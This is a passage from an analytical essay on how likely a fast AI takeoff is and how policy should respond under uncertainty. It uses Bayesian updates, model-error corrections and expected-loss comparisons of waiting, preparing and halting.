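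In every row, the speed-up raises the probability of a loop. A lack of acceleration would have lowered it from 10% to about 5% with a q of 15%, so not every result would have been evidence for a loop. The speed-up would be evidence against a loop only if it were more likely without one, and it is hard to see why it would be.

### Errors in the forecaster's model

A forecaster might have a model in which a fast takeoff is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a result should not be taken at face value. A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation's own argument is sound. The full probability is:

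P(event) = P(event, if sound) × P(sound) + P(event, if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

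The argument arose partly from fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is that reliable, so most of any remaining risk comes from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

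Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into three kinds: the background theory may not apply, the model may represent the situation badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. AI forecasting has had all three problems. Forecasters have used a growth theory borrowed from whole economies and models that leave out experiments or training runs, and the AI Futures Project's earlier model had a bug. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 75% and the calculation 95%, the argument has a 64% chance of being sound.

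Suppose such a model puts the chance of a fast takeoff within three years at 1%. If there is a 36% chance that the model is flawed, and a 15% chance of a takeoff if it is, the overall probability is about 6%. Lowering the model's estimate from 1% to 0.01% would barely change that result. The 15% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. But a forecaster who wants an overall probability below 1% has to believe that a takeoff would be very unlikely even if the model were wrong, and that needs a separate argument.

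Allowing for model error also lowers confident forecasts of a fast takeoff. If a model puts the probability of a takeoff at 90%, the same two assumptions reduce it to 63%.

A surprising result is a reason to trust a model less. Kokotajlo's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the boost from AI that his team inferred in November. Suppose he had been 80% confident in the model, and that such an outcome had a 20% chance if the model was flawed. His confidence should then fall to 44%, or stay somewhat higher if METR's estimate might be mistaken.

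Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Uncertainty about a bell curve's spread is enough to make a forecast fat-tailed. If a forecaster estimates the curve's center and spread from four past cases, an outcome at least four estimated standard deviations above the estimated center has about a 2% chance. If the center and spread were known, the chance would be 0.003%. Forecasters of an AI takeoff have fewer than four past cases. The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same reasoning to climate change in 2009, arguing that the small chance of extreme warming could dominate the expected damage.

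But a wider distribution also extends toward later dates. Surprisingly fast progress justifies moving a forecast earlier, but doesn't by itself justify more certainty about the new date. The AI Futures Project's dates moved years later in December 2025 and much earlier during 2026, so its error bands should be at least as wide as those changes. Lifland and colleagues published their November revision quickly because they thought it urgent. They warned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

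### Unequal costs

Preparation has to begin before a takeoff starts. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and transport a vaccine and give it to each person. Countries therefore need the factories and distribution systems before a dangerous virus exists.

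People could leave some problems for more capable AI to solve later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this won't work for every problem, because some challenges arise early and some opportunities to act close early.

The table compares three policies, again with invented numbers. An unprepared society loses 100 units in a fast takeoff. A society that prepares loses 1 unit by preparing, whether or not a takeoff comes, but reduces its loss from a takeoff to 60. A society that halts frontier AI development loses 30 units by halting, but reduces its loss from a takeoff to 10. The last three columns give the expected loss for different probabilities of a fast takeoff.

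| Policy | Loss with a takeoff | Loss without one | Expected loss at 1% | At 10% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 60 |
| Prepare | 61 | 1 | 1.6 | 7 | 37 |
| Halt | 40 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 36 |

Waiting is best if the chance of a takeoff is below 2.5%, preparing is best between 2.5% and 58%, and halting is best above 58%. Modest preparation can therefore be worthwhile even if a fast takeoff is unlikely, but with these numbers a halt is the best choice only if one is more likely than not. If an unprepared society would lose 10,000 units instead, and preparing and halting reduced that loss by the same proportions as before, a halt would be best above about 0.6%. People who expect a takeoff to cause human extinction often favor a halt for this reason, even when they are unsure that a takeoff is coming.

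*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the possible mistakes in deciding whether to sign a treaty to stop progress toward superintelligence. If countries wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If a country wrongly halts, it gives up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't sign or don't comply. How much a country loses by halting therefore depends on what other countries do, which the simple table leaves out.

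Expected losses are useful only to people who can agree on a probability. Researchers describe a decision as one under deep uncertainty when the people involved can't agree on the probabilities, how the system works, or how to value the outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, edited by Marchau and others (2019), is a standard text, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) brings the concept into the debate on AI safety. One approach that doesn't require an agreed probability is to choose the policy whose worst mistake is smallest. If a takeoff comes, waiting is 60 units worse than the best choice and preparing is 21 units worse. If none comes, preparing is 1 unit worse than the best choice and halting is 30 units worse. Preparing therefore has the smallest worst mistake, at 21 units.

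*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares AI forecasts to military planning scenarios. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The report favors measures that are useful on any timeline, such as expert staff in government and the ability to test AI systems. It also recommends that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, while policies on jobs can respond more to changes in the labor market, provided governments build the necessary programs in advance.

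The weakest assumption in the table is that preparation works. If it reduced the loss from 100 to 96 instead of 60, it would be worthwhile only if a takeoff had at least a 25% chance. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time. They consider this a reason to start immediately on whatever can be done quickly. It is also a reason to check each measure separately, because some, such as a five-year training program for inspectors, would not help with a takeoff in 2027.

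### Objections

The argument for preparing depends on a disaster's probability as well as its size. This answers the common objection that the same argument would justify preparing against any disaster. Sarma and colleagues make a version of this objection themselves when they say that an appeal to unequal losses, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. It is a good objection to an argument that relies only on the size of the disaster. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that a large asteroid impact has about a one-in-a-billion chance each year. At that probability, preparation in the example would prevent an expected loss of 40 billionths of a unit but use a whole unit. Preparing for the fast case is justified only because a fast takeoff has a known mechanism, measured values of r are close to the threshold, and the mechanism could explain a recent speed-up.

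The objection is also much weaker when applied to one measure at a time. If the first unit of preparation reduces the loss by 40 and the second by only another 4, the second is worthwhile only when the chance of a takeoff is above 25%. So the argument for some preparation doesn't justify unlimited preparation.

Critics also point out that exponential growth in nature and technology usually turns into an S-curve. Ord accepts this, but notes that the ceiling may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. The standard equation for an S-curve is:

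growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling and k the growth rate far below it. Growth stays within 10% of its original rate until A reaches a tenth of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, A can grow 100,000-fold before the slowdown becomes noticeable. A hyperbolic curve would probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential one, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability. The S-curve objection would be decisive with evidence that the ceiling is low, perhaps ten times today's level. The shape of the curve alone doesn't provide that evidence.

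Earlier predictions of a takeoff have also failed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) opens with the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts closely resembled both non-experts' forecasts and past forecasts that had failed. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a specific year.

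The failure of past takeoff predictions is a fairly weak reason to dismiss a fast takeoff. As a crude estimate, we can count the 61 years since Good's 1965 paper as 61 failed trials and apply Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. This gives about a 5% chance of a takeoff in the next three years. The rule's starting assumptions favor a takeoff, so 5% may be too high, but the rule also does not account for anything that has changed since 1965. Confident predictions of slow progress have done badly too. In Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

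*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but not by much so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This estimate does not account for slower growth in computing power and staff. An error of that size matters a great deal to someone planning for 2027, but it does little to support a plan that assumes no takeoff can happen before 2040.

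The hardest objection to answer is that preparing too much also does harm. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favor large companies over startups, barriers to open-source development that concentrate power, and limits on defensive uses of AI. Officials may give too much weight to the risk of preparing too little and too little weight to these harms, because everyone would notice a disaster but nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule kept researchers from pursuing. Chan and colleagues add the harm of delaying AI's benefits, such as medical treatments. If preparation in the example cost 5 units instead of 1, it would be worthwhile only above a 12.5% chance of a takeoff.

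Governments can reduce these costs by starting with measures that would be useful anyway and waiting for stronger evidence before adopting expensive ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI does with little supervision was 26% in August, and it would pass 50% in January 2027 if it kept rising by five percentage points a month. This measure is not quite the same as the one Sarma and colleagues propose, and Anthropic is only one company. They also warn against making such signs trigger policies automatically, because people dispute what each milestone means when it arrives. But a government that waits for agreement about every sign will lose most of the benefit of watching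 for them.

### What would justify dismissal

"Cannot be dismissed" is a much weaker claim than "is likely". In the decision example, a 3% chance of a fast takeoff is too high to dismiss, even though it makes a fast takeoff very unlikely. Mowshowitz objects to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but he still thinks it is a clear mistake to give it no significant chance. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027 or fails if they do.

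The weaker claim, that the fast case can't be dismissed, has the drawback of being hard to refute. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, says MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Two years later, AI had solved famous mathematical problems but still fell short of professional standards on much ordinary research work. That does not show that MIRI was wrong, since it had only declined to rule the possibility out. Anyone who makes this claim should therefore also give a rough probability and name the evidence that would lower it.

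A low and precise measurement of r would be the most direct evidence for dismissing the fast case. Given Tadepalli's uncertainty about r, the best guess would have to fall to about 0.36 to leave only a 1% chance that r exceeds 1. With half that uncertainty, a best guess of 0.6 would be low enough. Tadepalli calculates that learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while learning all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Even if r were low, a forecaster would still have to rule out a large one-time jump in research speed.

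A return to the old rate of progress would also be strong evidence against a self-sustaining loop, if companies kept using more AI in research. Suppose that a year of such results has a 10% chance if a loop exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The probability of a loop would then fall from the 31% in the middle row of the Bayes table to about 7%. A second such year would lower it to about 1%, if the two years were independent evidence. Progress limited by a deliberate slowdown would be little evidence either way.

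The case for dismissal would be even stronger if models kept failing at research judgment while their scores on checkable tasks rose, because full automation would then look distant whatever the value of r. Tests like Epoch AI's, repeated on each new generation of models, could show within a few years whether this is happening. Until then, a forecaster who gives a fast takeoff less than a few percent chance needs good reasons to believe both that the loop is weak and that the model behind that belief is reliable.
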